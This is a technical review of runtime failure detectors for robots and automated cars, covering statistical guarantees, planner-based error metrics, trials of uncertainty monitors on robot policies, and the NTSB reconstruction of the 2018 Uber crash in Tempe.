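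A detector calibrated by conformal prediction on fewer than 19 failures can guarantee 95% recall only by raising an alarm every time. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a drone's warning system with 25 unsafe runs, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without always raising an alarm is 1/26, or about 4%.

A guarantee on recall doesn't limit false alarms. In a robot grasping test, Luo and colleagues replaced the safety score with random numbers. The detector still met its recall guarantee, but it raised false alarms in 90 to 95% of safe cases. A random score can't distinguish failures from successes, so a threshold that catches 95% of failures also flags about 95% of safe cases. With the original score and a 5% miss rate, the false-alarm rate was 11%.

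The guarantee also fails if new failures differ from those used for calibration. A threshold calibrated on dry roads may catch 95% of failures there but miss most failures on ice. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions change. This is practical because the set can be small, but someone still has to observe the new failures.

A calibration set of 99 frames from a single crash contains only one failure, and the next crash may look entirely different. Luo and colleagues therefore drew one example at random from each driving scene. During operation, the guarantee can hold for each new frame individually even if misses cluster, so the detector may miss every frame of one crash. For a company with a large fleet, correlated misses could mean several accidents at once.

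The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Each set gives one threshold, and the true recall at that threshold may be above or below 95%. With 99 failures and continuous scores, about 45% of calibration sets give a true recall below 95%, and about 10% give one below 92%. Farid, Snyder and colleagues criticise conformal calibration for guaranteeing only this average, since a manufacturer usually has only one set.

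### Guarantees for a trained detector

Farid, Snyder and colleagues instead use PAC-Bayes theory, which gives a bound that holds with high probability over the training data. They treat each run in a new environment as one data point, so correlations between its frames don't matter. Training produces a probability distribution over detectors, from which they draw one for use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average share of runs that such a detector gets wrong is at most

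training error + √( (KL + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N ).

N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how far training moved the distribution from one chosen beforehand. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is at least 0.022, even if the distribution doesn't move. The term shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many environments. The researchers also derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms.

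They tested the method on a drone flying past obstacles and on an arm grasping mugs, with three versions of the arm's policy:

| Task | Simulated runs that fail | Guaranteed limit on detector error | Detector error in simulation | Wrong predictions on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
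| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The second column is also the error of a detector that never raises an alarm. For the arm's best policy, the guarantee improves on that only modestly, from 12.4% to 8.7%. On hardware, the drone's detector missed no failures, but only two failures occurred with scattered obstacles, and catching both is consistent with a true recall as low as 22%. Across the three arm policies, the detector caught 21 of 23 failures and raised false alarms in 8 of 67 successful runs.

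These bounds apply only to environments like those used in training. Farid, Snyder and colleagues also warn that rare failures make useful guarantees much harder to obtain. For example, a policy that succeeds in 99.9% of runs would fail only about ten times across 10,000 environments.

### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

Some researchers keep error-based labels but give more weight to errors that would change the machine's actions. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose such a measure for the software that detects objects around a self-driving car. They train a planner on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, as probabilities over a grid. They then run the planner on the same scene twice, with the true objects and with the detected ones, and add up the differences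 between the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) ).

The sum runs over future moments, x is the car's position, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A false detection straight ahead might reverse those probabilities, giving a divergence of 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. A false detection of a parked car behind would leave them unchanged, so the divergence would be zero. Average precision, a standard score for object detectors, penalises both mistakes about equally. PKL assumes that other road users don't react to the car during those few seconds.

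In a survey, Philion and colleagues showed people two sets of faulty detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. The researchers chose cases where PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size and heading. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. The survey also measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

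A later closed-loop test was less favourable to this type of measure. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) connected 16 object detectors to the same planner and ran them in the CARLA simulator. It tested a simpler measure than PKL, based on how far the detector's mistakes move the planned path. This measure's correlation with the number of collisions was 0.77, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.90 for average precision and 0.91 for the nuScenes score. Average precision with more weight on nearby objects did best, at 0.955. One possible reason for the weaker result is that the measure counts a change in the path the same whether it makes the car safer or less safe. The study also clearly shows that component-level error can predict closed-loop results, at least for a fixed planner and detectors of widely varying quality.

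A planner-centred score depends on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing only scores from the same planner. When *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners perfect information about the visible objects, one succeeded in 89.7% of driving events and the other in 56.8%. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates, without a full planner, how much effort a car would need to avoid a collision after each error.

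*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea in a detector that runs while the car drives. Suppose the car's software predicts that a neighbouring vehicle will stay in its lane. If the vehicle turns instead, the prediction is wrong, but the error matters only if the vehicle turns into the car's path. The detector samples many predicted futures and computes the planner's cost, which rises with danger and discomfort, for each one. It then compares these predicted costs with the cost of what actually happens. With 100 samples, for example, it could raise an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as the 95th-lowest predicted cost.

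To test the cost-based detector, the researchers inspected 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving and labelled 3.5% of them by hand as containing a harmful prediction error. The detector had a ROC area of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for one that flagged any unlikely movement. At its best threshold, the cost-based detector missed 7.9% of harmful errors and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other stretches. Because harmful errors were so rare, only about 28% of its alarms were correct. For the detector that flagged unlikely movements, about 6% of alarms would have been correct.

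The choice of label also undermined one of the detector's guarantees. Farid, Veer and colleagues derived a threshold that should miss at most 5% of cases in which the actual cost falls in the top 5% of predicted costs. It missed 13.9% of the errors labelled by hand. The person labelling defined harm more broadly than the guarantee did, and the best threshold in the test corresponded to roughly the top 35% of costs. The detector also can't flag an error until the other vehicle has departed from the prediction, and the test didn't measure whether that leaves the car enough time to react.

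### Runs with and without the detector

Once a fallback controller acts on an alarm, nobody can see whether the alarm was right. A drone that stops and lands might have been about to crash or to pass safely. When the detector stopped the drone, Farid, Snyder and colleagues repeated the trial without the detector. With a robot arm, they recorded the alarm and let the grasp continue. A repeated flight is never exactly the same, and letting a run continue is acceptable only if a failure does little damage.

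A simulator avoids both problems because researchers can run the same scenario twice with the same random events, once with the detector and fallback and once without. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes tests of this kind, which count the failures a monitor avoids and the times it intervenes unnecessarily.

Take the detector from the earlier example, with 190 correct alarms and 490 false ones. Suppose the fallback stops the machine safely after 120 of the correct alarms but acts too late after the other 70. Suppose also that it causes a failure after 10 of the false alarms, perhaps by braking in front of a lorry. The paired runs would then give:

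| Without the detector | Finishes with it | Stops safely with it | Fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 runs succeed | 9,310 | 480 | 10 |
| 200 runs fail | 0 | 120 | 80 |

The system prevents 120 failures, causes 10 and loses 480 tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Failures fall from 200 to 90, although a recall of 95% might suggest that only 10 would remain. Comparing only these totals would hide the 10 failures that the system causes.

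Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues define three measures for such comparisons. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from adding the monitor. Residual hazard is the safety gap between the monitored system and one with perfect perception. Availability cost is the useful work lost. If each failure counts as one unit of hazard and perfect perception would prevent them all, the safety gain in the example is 0.011 per run, the residual hazard is 0.009 and the availability cost is 0.049. Under these assumptions, the first two always add up to the hazard without the monitor, here 0.02. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to software that finds runways for landing aircraft. Several monitors together rejected about half of the images that caused errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

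Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what each outcome costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that responds to an alarm by resetting and starting again. The detector saves money only if its false-alarm rate per safe run is below

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × S / K,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the recall, S is the average saving from stopping a failing run early, and K is the average extra cost of a false alarm. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the time for a typical successful run at 0.1. With 13.7% of runs failing, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only about 3% of safe runs. A real monitor with 88% recall could afford 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it cost more than never intervening.

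They also compared this test with five common measures of detection and timing, over 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitors passed the common measures in 61 of 75 cases, but in none of the 15 combinations did a monitor clearly cost less than never intervening. This result depends on the costs they assumed, and all the failures were timeouts that caused no damage. If each failure also did damage worth one reset, a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms in about 13% of safe runs and still be worth using.

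### Clocks and other simple baselines

Some detectors get good scores without learning much about failure. In many robot tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time runs out. A program that only tracks elapsed time could then catch nearly every failure by raising an alarm once a run has lasted longer than most successful ones.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a published failure detector for robot policies, calibrating both the same way. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe runs without an alarm. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues collected 816 new runs with another policy. The clock scored 50% when all runs had the same length and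 96.5% when runs stopped at success. In the data used by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, run length alone gave a ROC area of 1.000.

A fairer test compares detectors at a fixed time, using only the runs still in progress. The clock then has the same value in every run, so it scores exactly 50%. On PushT, FIPER scored 53% a quarter of the way through the allowed time, which is indistinguishable from chance, though it beat chance on two other tasks. Giving more credit for earlier alarms also makes the test fairer. Under such a score, the calibrated clock never clearly beat FIPER, but an alarm at the best fixed step would still have scored higher than FIPER on two tasks.

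Distance to the boundary is another useful baseline, and it would have been useful in the taxiing study. A detector that uses camera images should outperform a simple rule based on distance or time to collision. Farid, Veer and colleagues included such a rule, which had a ROC area of 0.864. Their cost-based detector's 0.946 is therefore a real improvement, but a smaller one than the comparison with 0.693 suggests. Li and colleagues tested how much camera images add to a monitor that already uses elapsed time and the robot's state and actions. Over 1,248 runs, the images increased the ROC area by 0.0035, far less than the 0.02 the team had set in advance as a useful improvement.

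## Trials of failure detectors on robots and simulated cars

Few published trials compare a failure detector with a simple rule based on elapsed time or distance, so the detectors' scores need careful interpretation. Unlike the taxiing study, however, the trials test many signals on the same failures and report the results. In one trial on a simulated car, plain uncertainty did best.

### Early warnings on a simulated track

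In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used DAVE-2, NVIDIA's lane-keeping network, in the Udacity driving simulator. They trained their networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. For the test they used an existing collection of about 70 drives, in which the car left the track 265 times. Some drives took place in severe conditions, such as snow at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. In the rest, the weather was sunny but researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the steering network.

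The study measured uncertainty with ensembles of up to 120 networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, and compared them with two existing detectors. SelfOracle raises an alarm when a separate network, trained to compress and rebuild sunny images, rebuilds the current image badly. ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that most influence the steering. Each detector's threshold came from sunny drives without failures, at a level that such drives should rarely exceed. A detector caught a failure if its score passed the threshold about one, two or three seconds before the car left the track. Averaged over the three kinds of drive, the results were:

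| Detector | Failures caught 1 / 2 / 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct 1 / 2 / 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 99% / 84% | 100% / 100% / 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 97% / 84% | 81% / 81% / 71% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% / 95% / 83% | 39% / 38% / 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% / 79% / 64% | 67% / 60% / 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% / 89% / 82% | 25% / 25% / 24% |

The simulated car drives at 30 mph, and earlier work found that three seconds of warning is enough to prevent a failure at that speed. An ensemble of five models still caught 84% of failures three seconds ahead, and took only 2.5 milliseconds per image.

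The ensembles raised false alarms in some conditions, although Grewal and colleagues write in the abstract that even small ensembles catch most failures "without any false alarms". In severe conditions, only 42% of the alarms from the ensembles of five and ten networks were correct. With 50 networks, every alarm in those conditions was correct, but in milder bad weather 28% of the alarms for failures three seconds ahead were false. Grewal and colleagues also report each detector's results at the threshold that worked best for it in the test, whereas an engineer would have to choose the threshold beforehand.

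It is also unclear what the ensembles detected. The researchers say in their methods section that they counted false alarms on sunny drives, but in their results section they describe the share of correct alarms as measured in abnormal conditions. If the first description is right, the test contained no safe drives in snow, and a program that only recognised snow would have done well.

The sunny drives with faulty networks are better evidence. The ensemble of five detected 96% of those failures two seconds ahead and 81% three seconds ahead, with no false alarms. But its members were sound networks, and they appear to have scored images recorded while a faulty network steered. They may have disagreed because the view from the edge of the track was unusual. If all five had shared the fault, as the three controllers with gains near −0.15 did, their disagreement might have stayed low.

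### Scores trained on successful runs

The robot-arm trials that followed left out ensembles. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites the computation needed to run several models and earlier work in which a method called random network distillation (RND) did better. RND trains a small network, using only familiar data, to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is poor on unfamiliar data, and the size of the mismatch is the score.

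Their trial compared nine scores, none of which needed examples of failure. The policies performed four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The researchers also changed the conditions, for example by raising the simulated camera 10 cm mid-run and by giving the real robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. They used 2,000 runs for the simulated tasks and 50 for the real ones, and labelled each run by whether the robot finished the task.

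The researchers compared most of the scores with a conformal threshold that changes over the course of a run. They calibrated it on successful runs so that only a chosen share of new successful runs would set off an alarm. This limits false alarms, whereas the method from Luo and colleagues limits missed failures.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages use the best score in each setting, chosen after the results were known, so an engineer who had to pick one score in advance would do somewhat worse. The two most reliable scores in simulation both measure how unfamiliar an observation is, rather than uncertainty about the action. They were RND and logpZO, which estimates how likely an observation is under a model of successful runs.

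The main score based on the policy's own actions was STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples many action sequences at each step and measures how much they differ from those sampled a step earlier. In simulation, STAC had the best accuracy in 4 of 16 comparisons. But its alarms nearly always came after an average successful run would have ended, so a simple time limit could have given the same warning. With 256 samples, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

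On the real robot, a threshold calibrated under familiar conditions often worked badly under new ones. Some scores flagged nearly every run with the crumpled or green towel, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest this was partly because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it succeeded. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but requires collecting those runs first.

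A trial on a walking robot also used unfamiliarity as the warning sign. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, retrained a navigation policy so that unfamiliar camera images would produce unusual internal features. They tested a score based on these features on 180 ten-second recordings. In half of them, at the eighth second, the camera went black, the path was blocked or an obstacle suddenly appeared close by. The score separated the two halves better than RND and several other detectors trained outside the policy. However, the recordings were labeled by whether an event was staged, not by whether the robot collided, so the result doesn't show whether the score can distinguish harmful surprises from harmless ones.

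### Uncertainty in large robot models

Some vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, generate each action as a short series of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence. The model assigns a probability to each token it chooses, so engineers can get an uncertainty score without running the model again.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested four scores based on these probabilities. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the ROC areas were between 0.44 and 0.54, no better than guessing. For another model, π0-FAST, the best of the four reached 0.69 on new tasks. Sampling ten actions and measuring their spread worked better, with an area of about 0.71 averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark. The extra samples made π0-FAST take 2.2 times as long to produce an action.

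*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested a different score, which measures how much OpenVLA's actions disagree when the same image is shifted slightly in several ways. In 100 episodes, a black rectangle covered part of each image, which reduced success from 57% to 17%. The test compared steps within failed runs to see whether disagreement rises in the last 15 steps before an event such as a dropped object. The score's ROC area was 0.496. A score that stays equally high throughout a failing run would also get about 0.5, so the result rules out disagreement as a sign that failure is close, but disagreement could still be a sign that a run is going badly in general.

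How well an uncertainty signal works can also depend on the policy. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested several signals with two policies, X-VLA and π0.5. The tests covered six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy, and LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds disturbances to familiar tasks. Each signal was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that guesses at random gets a score close to the share of runs that fail.

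On LIBERO-Plus, STAC averaged 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5. On a real kitchen task, it scored 0.30 with X-VLA and 0.92 with π0.5. Different failure rates may explain some of this reversal, since they change the score that guessing would get. Even so, a good result for STAC with one model is weak evidence that it will work with another.

### Two signals together

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, the detector that Li and colleagues compared with a clock. FIPER raises an alarm only if an RND score for the camera features and the entropy of the sampled actions both stay high over several recent steps. It requires both because a robot can still succeed when an image is unfamiliar or the sampled actions are widely spread. Unlike variance, entropy can stay low when the samples form a few tight groups, such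 as left and right around an obstacle.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. FIPER caught 92% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the allowed time, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. At these rates, if a policy failed in one run out of ten, only about 23% of alarms would be correct.

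FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 74% for its action score alone and 67% for its RND score alone. Nearly all of the gain over the action score came from the two real tasks. On the simulated tasks, the action score alone was within a percentage point of FIPER.

Requiring both signs mainly reduced false alarms. If either score alone could have triggered an alarm at the same thresholds, the detector would have interrupted 95% of successful runs. A stricter type of threshold cut false alarms from 35% to 16% of successful runs, but it also lowered recall from 92% to 72%. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps based on results from these same five tasks, so the detector might perform worse on new ones.

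Seligmann and colleagues' detector raised an alarm if either of two signals was high. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal features from those in its training data. The second, action chunk consistency, compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. Unlike STAC, this comparison needs only one sampled plan per step. The whole detector added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision.

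Across six real tasks and two models, raising an alarm when either consistency or feature distance signalled a failure gave a larger area under the precision-recall curve than consistency alone in four cases, a smaller one in five and the same in three. On the kitchen task with π0.5, consistency scored 0.99, feature distance 0.62 and the combination 0.74, because the combination adds the weaker signal's false alarms to the stronger one's. Combining them is still useful when engineers can't tell in advance which signal will suit a task. Feature distance also tends to give earlier warnings, since consistency needs smoothing over many steps.

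### Learning from failed runs

If engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a detector on them directly. Gu and colleagues trained small networks, called SAFE, to predict whether a run would fail from a vision-language-action model's internal features. The only labels were the final outcomes. The researchers kept some tasks out of training, and compared ROC areas on the training tasks and the new ones:

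| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance to most similar stored features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 |

RND and logpZO had done best in the trial by Xu and colleagues, which trained and tested each detector on a single task. In the trial by Gu and colleagues, their scores dropped by about 0.09 on new tasks, and with OpenVLA they fell to 0.47 and 0.53. Gu and colleagues conclude that both detectors overfit to the training tasks. They had also modified the two detectors to use failed runs, so they did not test quite the same versions as Xu and colleagues. The spread of sampled actions requires no training on particular tasks, and it did equally well on the training tasks and the new ones.

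SAFE did better on average but still had the same problem. With π0-FAST, the ROC area of its simpler version fell from 0.90 to 0.80. That version also adds up its outputs over the run, so some of its ROC area could come from run length alone, and the trial did not include a detector based only on elapsed time to check this. On a real arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs per task, the simpler version of SAFE did best, while the other version only matched the detector that measures distance to stored features.

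In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) removed the effect of run length by comparing detectors at step 60 of 220, when all 1,400 runs were still in progress. They ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks and disturbed its inputs in seven ways, such as moving the camera or rewording the instruction. The policy succeeded in 751 runs, so a novelty detector that caught every disturbance would have raised a false alarm in more than half of the runs.

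VLA-Scope combines the type of disturbance, simple statistics of the robot's actions and the model's internal features. It had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 when tested on each task after training on the other nine, compared with 0.81 for SAFE's simpler version and 0.78 for the action statistics alone. However, all ten tasks belong to one family, and the same seven disturbances occurred in training and testing.

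When Zhu and colleagues read the score once, at step 60, it flagged 71% of the failing runs and 13% of the successful ones, so about 83% of the alarms were correct. But a robot that stops at the first alarm may never reach step 60. By that step, the score had crossed the threshold at least once in 84% of failing runs and 51% of successful ones. Of the runs that had crossed it, 59% failed, not much more than the 46% of all runs that failed.

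Mahato and Ren also trained a classifier on OpenVLA's internal features, in this case to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.97 under the disturbance used in training and 0.69 when the camera image was shifted instead. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the training and test runs started from the same positions. The steps just before a failure tend to come late in a run, so a classifier that only counted steps might also have scored well.

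With its threshold set on undisturbed runs, the classifier raised 3.3 alarms per undisturbed run. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs in the main test. Oddly, OpenVLA failed in none of the 100 runs in which Mahato and Ren altered the image's colours.

A label for a whole run doesn't show when the run went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* proposes a training method that uses only such labels but is meant to identify which actions indicate failure.

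### The trials side by side

Plain uncertainty often beats guessing in these trials, but it has no consistent lead over other signals:

| Trial | Uncertainty against chance or other signals | Combined signals or failure data | New tasks or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grewal and colleagues | Ensembles beat two other detectors | Not tested | Trained on sunny drives, tested in bad weather |
| Xu and colleagues | STAC sometimes most accurate, but late | Single scores, no failure data | Many false alarms on changed real tasks |
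| Gu and colleagues | Token scores near chance with OpenVLA, action spread better | Failure data helped on average | SAFE lost 0.03, RND and logpZO 0.09 |
| Römer and colleagues | Action entropy beat STAC, but a clock often matched FIPER | Requiring both signals helped on real tasks | Calibrated separately for each task |
| Seligmann and colleagues | STAC varied widely between models | Pair beat consistency alone in 4 of 12 cases | Features fitted to the model's own training data |
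| Zhu and colleagues | Not tested | Combining all inputs helped | New tasks, same disturbances |
| Mahato and Ren | Disagreement at chance just before failure | Trained classifier far better | Fell from 0.97 to 0.69 under a new disturbance |
| Wang, Loo and Hsu | Not tested, novelty scores only | No failure data | All recordings came from new places, half of them similar to the training data |

The figures in different rows aren't directly comparable. Mahato and Ren evaluate individual steps, while most of the others evaluate whole runs. Römer and colleagues average their results over ten threshold settings, while Grewal and colleagues report the result at the best setting. The same score can also be computed differently. Xu and colleagues computed STAC from 256 samples per step, Seligmann and colleagues from 32, and Gu and colleagues from 10, and it may be less reliable with fewer samples.

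### Smooth and confident failures

Each signal tends to miss some failures. Action chunk consistency works well when a robot becomes jerky and keeps changing its plan. It is weaker when the policy keeps repeating the same failed grasp, because each new plan is consistent with the last. In the trial by Seligmann and colleagues, feature distance did better on these repeated attempts and on runs in which the policy fell back on a default movement that did not fit the scene.

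Neither signal is likely to catch a policy that stops with high confidence or doesn't follow its instruction. For example, a robot told to pick up a red cup may pick up a blue one in a smooth, familiar motion, and sampling more actions wouldn't reveal the mistake if all the samples reach for the blue cup. Cowling's policies that never left their rest position may be a similar case, since a policy can have low uncertainty about staying still.

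Early on, a harmless pause and the start of a stall can look much the same. Zhu and colleagues describe a stall that their detector missed. At step 60 the arm was making small movements, nothing looked wrong, and the estimated risk was 42%, below the 50% threshold. The arm then hardly moved from about step 68 to step 180, when time ran out. In another run, the risk rose to 52% when the arm paused briefly while grasping, but the arm then secured the object and finished the task at step 103.

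The researchers also saw OpenVLA fail to grasp an object and then move as if it were lifting and carrying it. A detector has to check the object itself to catch this reliably, but Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simpler signals, such as whether the gripper was open or closed. Those signals might not change at all when a square is left tilted on its peg.

FIPER's rule also misses any failure that shows only one of its two signs. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to monitor the scene and assess whether the robot is doing its task. Such a model could detect the wrong cup, but it is slow, and Römer and colleagues point out that it usually raises an alarm only after the mistake is visible.

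### After the alarm

Most of these trials did not test a response to the alarm. Grewal and colleagues never had the simulated car brake or hand over control, so they did not test whether the three seconds of warning could prevent failures. Mahato and Ren had the robot respond by sending a dummy command, repeating its last action or giving up, but they stress that none of these simple responses is a recovery method.

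Wang, Loo and Hsu did test recovery, on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot with 20 trials for each kind of failure. Their system finds the part of the image that made the input unfamiliar, then turns away from it or backs up along the robot's recent path. If several attempts fail, it asks for help, which counts as the right response to a dead end or a blacked-out camera. For comparison, they kept the same detector but chose the response at random:

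| Failure | Detected | Handled, informed response | Handled, random response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out camera | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 of 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way out | 20 of 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Sudden close obstacle | 18 of 20 | 17 | 11 |

The two systems detected equally many failures, so a trial that ended at the alarm would have shown no difference between them. With the informed response, the robot sometimes failed to escape a blocked path because the system highlighted the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the path. The trials did not include the original policy, so they don't show how many of the situations it would have handled without a detector.

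*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) also describes a system that both detects unsafe actions and responds to them. The system learns from failures in a realistic simulation which actions keep a robot arm safe. When the policy proposes any other action, the system computes a recovery action. On a real arm, policies that had failed under disturbances completed their tasks consistently when the system was added.

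## What accident and recall records show

Researchers arranged many of the failures in the detector trials. Records from public roads cover unplanned failures, and some show how a mistake led to a collision. Crash investigators produce the most detailed records. Recall filings, which manufacturers write for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, are shorter.

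### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

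Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and usually assigned it a goal based on that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be expected to continue along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions), but stopped using the history whenever the object's class changed. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

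| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
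| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so a test that counted only missed objects would have found no error. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which was a perception error. Her successive positions could still have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path each time it changed her class. When the class stayed the same long enough for a new history to form, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. For about four seconds, every prediction placed her outside the car's lane, and such a persistent error does more harm than a brief one.

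Even classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough to predict the crossing, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### Design decisions after the perception error

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking beyond Uber's limits of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of increase. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

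Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous. Cruise, another robotaxi company, later recalled software that could brake unexpectedly and cause a closely following vehicle to hit the back of its cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

The system was designed to brake hard after the pause only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

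The speeds in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of how much each decision mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and had about 22 metres left. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Under Uber's limits, deceleration could build up only slowly, so braking from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped much less than removing both the pause and the limits. With a correct prediction, the car could have stopped even within the limits if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, which was more than three seconds after it first detected the pedestrian.

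Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The human operator was the main fallback, but she spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn.

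Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer paused before emergency braking. When Uber reran the crash in simulation, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. However, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version also contained other changes, so the rerun doesn't show how much each change helped.

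### An alarm for changing classes

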